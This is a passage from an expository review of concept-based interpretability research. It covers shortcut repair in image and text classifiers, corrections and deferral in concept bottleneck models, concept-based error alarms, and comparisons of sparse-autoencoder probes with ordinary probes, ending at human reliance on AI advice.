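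Choosing between versions of a repair was difficult because the smallest groups had only two validation images. RR-ClArC was affected most because it has many settings, and small changes to them can have large effects. Even on Follicles, which has more images, Delzer and Bender used the validation set to choose a version of P-ClArC with a mean group accuracy of 76.6%. Another version, which differed only in how they computed the concept vector, would have scored 81.1%.

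### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Hospitals rarely have labels for shortcuts. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they had to draw the groups by hand. For tissue samples, SpRAy sometimes picked out a black bar in a few images instead of the hospital's colour. For blond hair, it often grouped the portraits by background instead of gender. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

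These are the averages for the five datasets, again with mean group accuracy first:

| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFR | 69.6% / 44.0% | 65.7% / 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% / 51.2% | 70.2% / 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% / 52.0% | 74.3% / 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% / 57.8% | 75.8% / 48.4% |

With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC no longer beat Group DRO in worst-group accuracy, and P-ClArC fell behind. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's mean group accuracy was 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. For smiling faces, RR-ClArC scored 57.0% because mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose the wrong version. Another of the 20 versions that did best on those images would have done about as well as the best version with true labels.

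### Repair with generated images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the best overall results in Delzer and Bender's comparison. It uses explanations but not concept vectors. A generator makes small changes to a training image until the biased network changes its answer. If the network relies on the watermark, the generator may turn "not smiling" into "smiling" by making the watermark bolder. A teacher then judges whether the person is smiling. If not, CFKD adds the new image to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". This adds images to the groups that were too small, and nobody has to label the shortcut.

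CFKD's mean group accuracy averaged 84% over the nine datasets, and its worst-group accuracy averaged 63%, slightly above RR-ClArC's 61%. But CFKD did not help on the "one" version of the tissue dataset, where mean group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The teacher in this experiment was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD used knowledge that the other methods lacked. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) found that a human teacher also improved a network on the squares task. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's performance to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from having more images.

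Sidney Bender helped invent CFKD, and most of the results in the two papers are the same, so the papers don't count as independent confirmation. On the "both" version of Blond, however, DFR scored 73.1% in one paper and 77.5% in the other, although the uncorrected network scored 72.7% in each. The higher figure would put DFR ahead of both ClArC methods on that dataset, so gaps of a few points between methods may mean little.

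Bender and colleagues also tried CFKD on tissue samples with UNI, a network already trained on medical images. When they trained only a final layer on top of UNI, mean group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. CFKD's lead over DFR was 1.6 percentage points, compared with nearly seven for a network trained from scratch.

### Deleting concepts from a text classifier

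DFR and Group DRO can't work if a group has no examples. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested a repair for this situation in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

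Their procedure, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split the language model's activations into concepts. It then uses gradients to estimate how much setting each concept's coefficient to zero would change the classifier's output, because testing thousands of concepts one at a time would be slow. For example, if a concept has a coefficient of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 per unit of the coefficient, setting the coefficient to zero should lower the output by about 0.6.

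This left 67 concepts with a substantial effect. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set their coefficients to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same skewed biographies.

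They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is the share of predictions that fit the person's gender, and 50% would mean no connection between predictions and gender.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
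| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With the extra training, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. The SAE concepts seem to have been important, because when Marks and colleagues removed 55 individual neurons instead, worst-group accuracy was only 41.5%, even though they used the balanced data to choose the neurons.

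The researchers judged the concepts themselves, knowing that gender was the shortcut. Someone who didn't know this might have kept some of the concepts the researchers deleted. The experiment also covers only one pair of professions and one small language model. If a developer could find even a few biographies of male nurses and female professors, retraining on those might work as well, but Marks and colleagues didn't test this.

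SHIFT can also miss a shortcut that the SAEs fail to capture. The SAEs in this experiment left out 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and people can't inspect or delete concepts in that remainder. The remainder can't have held much of the gender information that the classifier used, since the classifier's predictions matched gender only 54% of the time after the deletions.

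## Can concepts catch or correct errors while a classifier is in use?

Even a repaired classifier will get some cases wrong. A user of a concept bottleneck model can try to fix these errors by correcting the concepts the model predicted. The concepts may also help users spot cases that need attention.

### Supplying the right values

In the original intervention experiments, Koh and colleagues used a validation set to rank the ten knee X-ray concepts, then corrected them in that order for every patient. Correcting the first two reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, they had to correct several groups of related concepts before accuracy rose much. They picked the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

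The correct values came from the datasets' labels, not from people looking at the images. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because those results assume that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The X-ray labels are somewhat more realistic, since most record the judgement of a single radiologist instead of a panel. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, but they say confirming it would require studies with people. Radiologists also use these concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so one who supplies all ten has done most of the grading herself, and interventions save her work only if a few are enough.

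How much the corrections helped depended on the training method. The independent model, whose predictor learned from true concept values, performed slightly worse than the others before any corrections but better after all ten. A jointly trained X-ray model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its concepts didn't match their names well. Corrections also helped less when the predictor was a simple weighted sum instead of a small network, although both were about equally accurate without corrections. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference. Developers therefore need to test how a model responds to corrections, since they can't infer it from how accurately the model predicts classes and concepts.

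### Which concept to ask about

No birdwatcher will check 112 concepts for every photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several policies for choosing which ones to ask about:

- Random choice, as in the original bird experiment.
- Uncertainty: ask about the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
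- Contribution: ask about the concept that currently has the most influence on the class scores.
- Expected change: ask about the concept whose true value is likely to change the class probabilities most.
- Expected certainty: ask about the concept whose true value is likely to leave the model surest of the class.

For expected change, the score of a concept with predicted probability p is

(1 − p)·KL(y₀ ‖ y) + p·KL(y₁ ‖ y)

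where y holds the current class probabilities, y₀ and y₁ are what they would become if the concept were absent or present, and KL is again the divergence between two sets of probabilities.

The policies can select different concepts. In the earlier example, the encoder gave the bird a value of 0.1 for "striped" and 0.2 for "crest", and the species had a probability of 0.25. The uncertainty policy selects the crest, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5. But finding stripes would raise the species' probability to 0.83, so checking for stripes has an expected change of about 0.08 in that probability, compared with 0.04 for the crest, despite the low value for stripes. The bird did have stripes, so the uncertainty policy would have wasted its first question. This policy is weakest where the encoder is confident and wrong, because it leaves confident values until last.

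Choosing concepts by uncertainty still worked well on average. To halve the error on bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts chosen at random but only 12 chosen by uncertainty. The advantage was smaller when each question covered a whole group of concepts. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups when chosen at random and 7 when chosen by uncertainty. This second comparison is closer to practice, since a person who looks at a bird's wing can judge all the concepts for its colour at once. On a dermatology dataset, choosing by expected change was the best practical policy, but its lead over random choice was smaller.

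Expected change also takes more computing. With 112 concepts, the predictor has to run 226 times per image. This matters little when the predictor is small and an expert's time is expensive.

### When the expert may be wrong

These policies assume that the person always answers correctly. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption. For each concept, and for the class, their model can either answer or defer to a person. A wrong answer from the model costs 1. Deferring costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. (This λ is the price of asking, not the weight on the concepts.) The model should therefore defer when

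P(model is wrong) > λ + P(person is wrong)

If the model has a 30% chance of error and the person 20%, deferring to the person is worthwhile at λ = 0.05, because 0.20 + 0.05 is less than 0.30. It is not worthwhile at λ = 0.15, because the sum is then 0.35.

Training can't minimise this cost directly, so Pugnana and colleagues add "defer" as an extra option for each prediction and use a smoother loss, which rewards the model for deferring on training examples that the person labelled correctly. They prove that minimising the smoother loss also minimises the original cost, provided the concept predictors share no weights and learn separately from the class predictor. The method needs a record of the person's right and wrong answers on the training images.

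They tested the system on 10,000 everyday photographs in ten classes, for which people had supplied real, sometimes mistaken, class labels. The concepts had no such human labels, so the simulated person always got those right. When deferring carried no penalty, the system's accuracy was 98.4%, and the model named the class itself for 82% of the images. An ordinary network that could defer only the class scored 94.7%. At λ = 0.5, where the penalty makes deferring rarely worthwhile, the concept model scored 82.9% and the ordinary network 87.8%. The concept model's lead thus depended on a low penalty for deferring and a person who never misjudged a concept.

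On bird photographs, the simulated person made mistakes about concepts but always knew the species. When λ was 0.1 or more, letting the model defer concepts to this person made no significant difference to its accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that deferring concepts to people who may be wrong about them has no advantage. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, so a person who made mistakes could improve it little.

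Deferral could still help with single images. For a photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model deferred on only five of the 112 concepts, and the answers corrected its prediction of the species. But a user who always knows the species could simply name it. An experiment would be more informative if the expert could make mistakes about both the concepts and the species, and if deferring on a concept carried a smaller penalty than deferring on the species. Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that their equal penalties may be unrealistic.

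### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Classifiers make more mistakes on images that differ from their training data, so corrections could be especially valuable for those images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on such images, which they made mainly by adding specks of noise to photographs.

Plain concept bottleneck models recovered well from image noise when a person corrected their concepts. With all 112 bird concepts, noise reduced one model's accuracy from 71.0% to 14.4%. Correcting every concept raised it to 98.0%, the same as when every concept was corrected on clean photographs. Each correction replaces a predicted value with a constant, so once all of them are corrected, nothing from the noisy image reaches the predictor.

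Models that give the predictor information beyond the concepts lack this protection. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction switches from one list to the other. If the image is unfamiliar, the extra information in both lists may be unlike anything the predictor was trained on, and it remains after the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

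Suppose the presence of stripes adds 3 to the score for "zebra", and the extra information adds 0.5 on a clear photograph but −6 on a noisy one. If a user sees the stripes in the noisy photograph and sets "striped" to 1, the score for "zebra" is 3 − 6 = −3, which is still negative even though the user's correction was right.

Their remedy, the mixture of concept embeddings model (MixCEM), reduces the extra information when the encoder is unsure about a concept. It represents the concept as

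c = c̄ + (1 − H(p))·r(x), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c̄ is a fixed list of numbers, the same for every image, r(x) is the extra information from image x, and p is the encoder's probability for the concept. There is one such sum for "present" and another for "absent". The entropy H(p) is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. If p is 0.6 for the noisy zebra, the factor 1 − H(p) is about 0.03, and the corrected contribution is 3 − 0.03 × 6, or about 2.8. But if p is 0.98, the factor is 0.86 and the contribution is about −2.2. MixCEM therefore relies on the encoder giving probabilities near 0.5 for unfamiliar images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that concept predictions were more uncertain on noisy bird photographs. During training, they drop the extra information at random and penalise errors the predictor makes with only the fixed lists and the true concepts.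 They usually also calibrate the probabilities after training.

The table gives accuracy before and after the researchers corrected every concept. The bird models had only a quarter of the usual concepts. The face models had six concepts for sorting portraits into 256 classes.

| Task and model | Clean images | Noisy images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, concept embedding model | 74.4% → 92.1% | 6.8% → 44.6% |
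| Birds, MixCEM | 74.6% → 96.6% | 11.6% → 90.4% |
| Faces, plain concept bottleneck model | 24.2% → 40.2% | 10.7% → 40.2% |
| Faces, hybrid model | 35.4% → 36.4% | 10.7% → 10.9% |
| Faces, concept embedding model | 34.9% → 54.8% | 6.5% → 11.8% |
| Faces, MixCEM | 35.5% → 69.2% | 11.8% → 62.5% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues included a demanding baseline, a classifier that receives the corrected concepts but not the image. It scored 54.8% on faces when given all six concepts, so the concept embedding model did much worse than this baseline on noisy images of faces, even though it also had the image. MixCEM beat the baseline when all the concepts were correct, but scored 2 to 8 points below it when only 40% to 80% of them had been corrected.

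MixCEM's advantage is also smaller when the list of concepts is complete. With all 112 bird concepts available and 40% of the concept groups corrected, it scored 90.8% on noisy photographs, compared with 90.3% for an earlier concept embedding model whose training simulates corrections. Without corrections, no model was usable on these photographs, and even MixCEM got only 17% of them right. The person making corrections also has to recognise the concepts, which heavy noise might prevent.

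Shortcuts are a different problem from noise because they may leave the encoder confident. Koh and colleagues tested this by giving each bird species its own kind of background in training and reassigning the backgrounds in the test images. Without any corrections, their concept bottleneck models were 50% to 52% accurate, compared with 37% for a standard network. They attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept, so the encoder sees it against several backgrounds. The standard network didn't learn from the concept labels, which may also account for part of the gap. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reused these images with the full list of concepts, the plain model did better than MixCEM before corrections. With an incomplete list, MixCEM did best before and after corrections.

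### Using concepts as an alarm

A mismatch between the predicted class and the detected concepts may help people notice that a case needs correction, for example if a network predicts "zebra" but detects no stripes. A plain concept bottleneck model is poorly suited to this check because it computes the class from the concepts, so the two will usually agree even when both are wrong. The check works better when the class prediction doesn't depend on the predicted concepts.

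Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) automated such a check in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*. For every pair of classes, they define a "concept" as whatever those two classes share and the others lack. With cats, dogs and zebras, the concepts are cat/dog, cat/zebra and dog/zebra. They add a layer to a trained network to predict which of these are present. If the network predicts "cat", the first two should be present and the third absent. If the layer detects only cat/dog, two of the three values match, so the prediction fails a check that requires all three to match.

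| Images | Accuracy on all | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 89% | 93% (91% of images) | 48% (9% of images) |
| Clothing, 10 classes | 92% | 99% (70% of images) | 77% (30% of images) |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 59% | 65% (84% of images) | 30% (16% of images) |

In the first row, the check caught about two in five of the network's errors, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Some of the flagged images were hard for people too. People shown photographs from this collection identified 91% of those that passed the check and 83% of those that failed.

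Nanda and colleagues got comparable accuracy on accepted images with a plain confidence score, using the network's calibrated class probabilities and a threshold that accepted the same share of images. This is unsurprising because the labels for their concepts follow entirely from the class labels and add no new knowledge about the images. These are also not concepts in the usual sense, since people can't necessarily name what a dog and a truck share. Concepts with their own labels, such as "striped", might provide a more independent check, although their detectors can learn shortcuts too.

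The check had a clearer advantage against tampering. An attacker can often change a network's prediction by altering the image in ways people can't see. On the ten-class photographs, the check caught at least 98% of the images altered with three standard methods, but only 41% of those altered with a fourth. An attacker who knew about the check could change the concepts to match the new class, but this took alterations about 17 times as large, and people noticed them 85% of the time. An attacker could pass the confidence check with much smaller alterations. With 100 classes, the concept check caught only about half of the altered images.

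More recent models have built-in warning signals. In MixCEM, the entropy of a concept's probability tends to rise when an image is unfamiliar, and it identifies which concept is uncertain. But Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use entropy to limit the extra information, not to flag images, so their results don't show whether it would detect errors better than the class probability does.

The deferring model of Pugnana and colleagues learns when a person is likely to do better, so its deferrals also warn of possible errors. On artificial data, with a person who never made mistakes, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network that could defer, over a range of penalties for deferring. With the penalty λ set to 0.15, it passed 17% of the class decisions to the person, compared with 45% for the ordinary network, but it also asked about individual concepts. This may be a better use of the person's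 time if questions about concepts are quick to answer, but it doesn't show that concepts detect errors more accurately.

### Concepts that change while the class stays the same

An alarm based on the predicted class can also miss errors in the concepts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed that deliberate changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can alter a model's concepts without altering its class. They tested handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays, using images for which the model had predicted the class and most of the concepts correctly. In jointly trained models, they removed 62% to 67% of the concepts they targeted or, for the X-rays, changed the concept's value by a large amount. Models that learned the concepts first and the class afterwards were somewhat less vulnerable, at 44% to 56%.

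A doctor might then see a severe bone spur listed beside an unchanged arthritis grade and consider treating a problem that doesn't exist. Changes that didn't target particular concepts removed at most 4% of the concepts, so the main danger is deliberate tampering.

Sinha and colleagues reduced the problem by adding slightly altered images to the training data with their original concept labels. With the best version of this training, the same kind of tampering succeeded for 18% of the targeted concepts on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on X-rays. The training did less to keep false concepts out of the bird model. The number of concepts that tampering could add, as a share of those originally present, fell from 33% to 23% with the same version and to 13% with another.

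## Do classifiers built on discovered concepts generalise better?

Developers can train a new classifier on concepts that an algorithm has discovered, instead of correcting an existing classifier's concepts case by case. A classifier trained on a network's raw activations can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. With 100 training texts and 3,000 activations per text, a linear classifier can almost always separate two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A classifier trained on only 16 meaningful concepts is much less able to fit chance patterns, so researchers expected it to make fewer errors on new data, especially under distribution shift.

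Most tests of this idea use text. Researchers run texts through a language model, split its activations into concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and train a probe on the coefficients of a few concepts. They compare this SAE probe with an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations.

There were also reasons to doubt that SAE concepts would help. Somebody has to choose the 16 concepts from the more than 100,000 in a large SAE, and some of these will match the labels of a small training set by chance. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so their concepts may leave out information necessary for the task.

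### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page and whether a person or a chatbot had written a text. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, and repeated the main experiments on a model from Meta.

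Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained on the 16 or 128 concepts whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, applied to the raw activations.

With this many methods, some SAE probe will usually score best on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a developer would, before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the test score. For example, if an ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.91 in the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 in validation and 0.89 in the test, the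 developer will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had not expected a gain here, because overfitting is a smaller problem when there is plenty of data. They therefore made the tasks harder in three ways:

- Scarce data: they trained on as few as two examples.
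- Class imbalance: they varied one class's share of the examples from 5% to 95%.
- Label noise: they flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings, although the procedure sometimes selected them for as many as 40 tasks. In the label-noise setting, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

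Kantamneni and Engels had published a more optimistic account of their early results, and later added a note to it calling the new results "substantially more negative". In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results kept disappearing when they found stronger baselines. For instance, SAE probes that read only the last word or word fragment of each text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each concept's highest coefficient anywhere in the text, but the baselines were still reading only the end. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

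Some earlier successes of classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features may reflect how they were tested. Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, but they used a single dataset and combined activations across the text in a way that worked poorly in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reported better results than baselines on safety-related tasks, but their baselines read only one position in the text. They left robustness under distribution shift to future work.

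### A concept that worked only in English

Kantamneni and colleagues tested an SAE probe and ordinary logistic regression on eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training data. They changed the language in three tasks, and altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three others. The last two used harder tests of grammar and logic. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

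One possible reason was that the SAE probes had picked up shortcuts. To test this, the researchers built an eight-concept probe for each of three tasks with poor results. One language model described the concepts, and another ranked them by relevance, putting likely shortcuts last. If shortcuts were the problem, removing the lowest-ranked concepts should have helped.

Keeping only the top concept raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for the logic task. On the third task, recognising politicians, this pruning apparently lowered the AUC by 0.077. The paper describes this change as an increase, but concludes from it that the task needs all eight concepts, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. The two gains were much smaller than the drop in AUC caused by the shift, so shortcuts were probably not the main problem.

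The "living room" task suggests another explanation. One concept identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the concept was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" was therefore too broad. A person looking for shortcuts would have kept the concept because it was relevant to the task, but it covered only part of what the probe needed to detect.

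A single SAE concept for ungrammatical text was right more often than an ordinary probe on the mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset. These were the sentences, about 25% of the total, where a majority vote of three language models disagreed with the label. But the concept and the probe were about equally accurate on the whole dataset, so the concept must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

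### Harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained the probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test set included harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

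The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.999 on these unfamiliar requests. The best single SAE concept couldn't fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 concepts did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the loss came from the SAE itself. A linear probe trained on activations rebuilt by the original SAE had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations when tested on familiar requests, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. This probe wasn't limited to a few concepts, so the SAE must have discarded information that mattered mainly under distribution shift.

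The experiment was somewhat unfair to SAEs, partly because the ordinary probe's near-perfect score left SAE probes almost no room to do better. The team also used SAE concepts to improve the data for both kinds of probe. By inspecting these concepts, they noticed that only the harmless examples in an early version contained questions, so a probe could have used question marks as a shortcut. Correcting this helped the ordinary probe too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

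The DeepMind team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They said these results alone wouldn't have justified the decision, but several other studies had also found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some purposes, such as investigating mysterious failures.

Smith and colleagues were unsure how much their experiment showed, because even a perfect SAE might not help if "harmful" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or if the SAE represents shortcuts as clearly as valid concepts. Marks, who had helped develop SHIFT, the method for deleting gender concepts from a classifier of biographies, similarly argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He thought a fairer test would let a person decide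 which concepts to keep or delete, as SHIFT does. He also acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words works well on the biographies, which makes SHIFT's success there less impressive.

Neel Nanda, a senior member of the DeepMind team, replied that his colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the result. He thought that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but that such a clear gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The experiment can't show why the SAE probes failed, but a developer choosing a detector for harmful requests would still have good reason to use the ordinary probe.

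### Choosing a concept that transfers

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether probes can tell if a question is answerable. They looked for single SAE concepts that predicted this on 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested those concepts on four other kinds of question. On the questions about short passages, the best concepts were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for ordinary probes.

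On the other kinds of questions, neither the concepts nor the ordinary probe was consistently better. A few concepts matched the probe on a second set of questions about passages, and both the probe and several concepts did well on equations. The concepts did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about celebrities' ages, which the model could answer only if it knew of the person, some concepts did fairly well but the probe did badly. Combining several concepts improved accuracy on the original questions, but on the others it was no better than using the best single concept.

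Heindrich and colleagues later found concepts that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but their search on the original questions had not selected these concepts. An SAE can therefore contain a useful concept that a developer can't identify from the training data alone. Examples from the new setting would help the developer find it, but the developer could also use them to retrain an ordinary probe.

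### Better dictionaries

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the concepts were poor because the SAEs were badly trained. One known problem is feature absorption, in which a specific concept takes over part of a more general one. For example, a concept for words starting with S may end up covering only the short ones, so a probe that relies on it will miss the longer ones.

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by replacing a random 30% of the words and word fragments in the SAE's training texts with "...". This breaks up common combinations. On Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, the average AUC rose by 1.48% for one small language model and 2.4% for another, but SAE probes still did worse than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had also compared eight SAE designs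 from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that ordinary probes also have a weakness when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. A language model may represent more concepts than it has activations, in which case their directions have to overlap. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the directions are (1, 0) for "insult", (0, 1) for "question" and (−1, −1) for "French". The training texts are insulting questions and French questions.

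An insulting question that contains 0.9 of "insult" and 0.6 of "question" has the activations (0.9, 0.6). In French questions, the first activation is never above zero. A probe can therefore detect strong insults perfectly by checking whether the first activation is above 0.5. But a French insult with 0.9 of "insult" and 0.8 of "French" has the activations

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−1, −1) = (0.1, −0.8)

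and the probe misses it. A method that knows the three directions can still recover the right amounts, because no other combination of at most two concepts in positive amounts produces these activations.

An SAE's encoder estimates the amount of each concept in one step, using a rule learned from its training data, so it might also fail on new combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared it with FISTA, an older algorithm that estimates the amounts separately for each input through repeated small corrections. On artificial data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, FISTA led to about 97% accuracy on new combinations when it had the true concept directions. SAE probes had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

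When the researchers kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, the results barely improved. They conclude that the main fault is in the dictionary rather than the encoder. The dictionary's directions are often far from the true ones, as Choi and colleagues also found.

FISTA can also be combined with a method that learns the directions. With up to 500 concepts, the combined method reached 92% accuracy on new combinations of concepts, compared with 83% for an ordinary probe. With many more concepts, it did worse than the probe because it too learned poor directions. A language model probably represents far more than 500 concepts, so the method does not yet solve the problem.

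Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested FISTA with a learned dictionary on eight text tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Its average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary probe and 94.6% for an SAE probe. These tasks didn't involve new combinations of concepts, because no public text dataset is designed with some combinations held back for testing. The evidence on new combinations therefore comes entirely from artificial data.

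### Results on images

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* compares linear classifiers trained on the activations of three image networks with classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) coefficients. The training photographs came from ImageNet. The table shows accuracy with raw activations first, then with SAE coefficients.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
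| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 83.2% → 83.8% | 79.7% → 81.9% | 80.1% → 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% → 75.5% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 68.6% → 66.4% |
| Sketches | 62.2% → 63.4% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 28.8% → 25.4% |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2% → 61.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 5.0% → 2.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2% → 66.3% | 57.5% → 55.8% | 27.3% → 23.2% |
| Mean of the four shifted sets | 67.6% → 66.7% | 55.8% → 55.4% | 32.4% → 29.4% |

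SAE coefficients lowered mean accuracy on the shifted sets for all three networks, although the researchers conclude that SAEs improve generalisation. With DINOv2, the coefficients helped on three of the four sets, but the loss on artistic renditions outweighed those gains. The SAE classifiers also had eight times as many inputs as the others, so this experiment doesn't test whether using only a few concepts reduces overfitting.

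Other image studies use SAE concepts to control what a classifier learns. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) limits how CLIP's activations can change during further training on ImageNet. It had the highest average accuracy on shifted images, but beat WiSE-FT by only 0.2 percentage points. WiSE-FT doesn't use concepts and combines the network's weights from before and after the further training.

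In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) deleted suspect concepts before training a classifier, which is closer to the kind of test Marks recommends. They wanted to predict from images of prostate tissue whether a patient's cancer would return within five years. Two scanning setups had each imaged the same 8,141 tissue samples, so differences between paired images came from the setup, not the patient. They used an SAE to split a pathology network's activations into 3,840 concepts and trained a linear classifier on these concepts to tell the two setups apart. They set the concepts with the largest weights in that classifier to zero, then trained a new classifier on images from only one setup to predict relapse.

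Deleting these concepts improved predictions on images from other setups. However, the best number to delete depended on whether the test images came from a setup used in training, so a hospital might need its own labelled images to choose that number. Developers could also use the paired images to remove scanner information directly from the raw activations, so the improvement doesn't show that the SAE was necessary.

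## Do people make better decisions when they see the concepts?

When a classifier advises a person who makes the final decision, showing that person the concepts might reduce errors without changing the classifier. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments with people.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was the more common problem, although this depended heavily on context.

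Suppose a classifier is right in a share a of cases. Let r be how often the person decides correctly when the advice is right, and s how often they do so when it is wrong. The accuracy of the team is

a·r + (1 − a)·s

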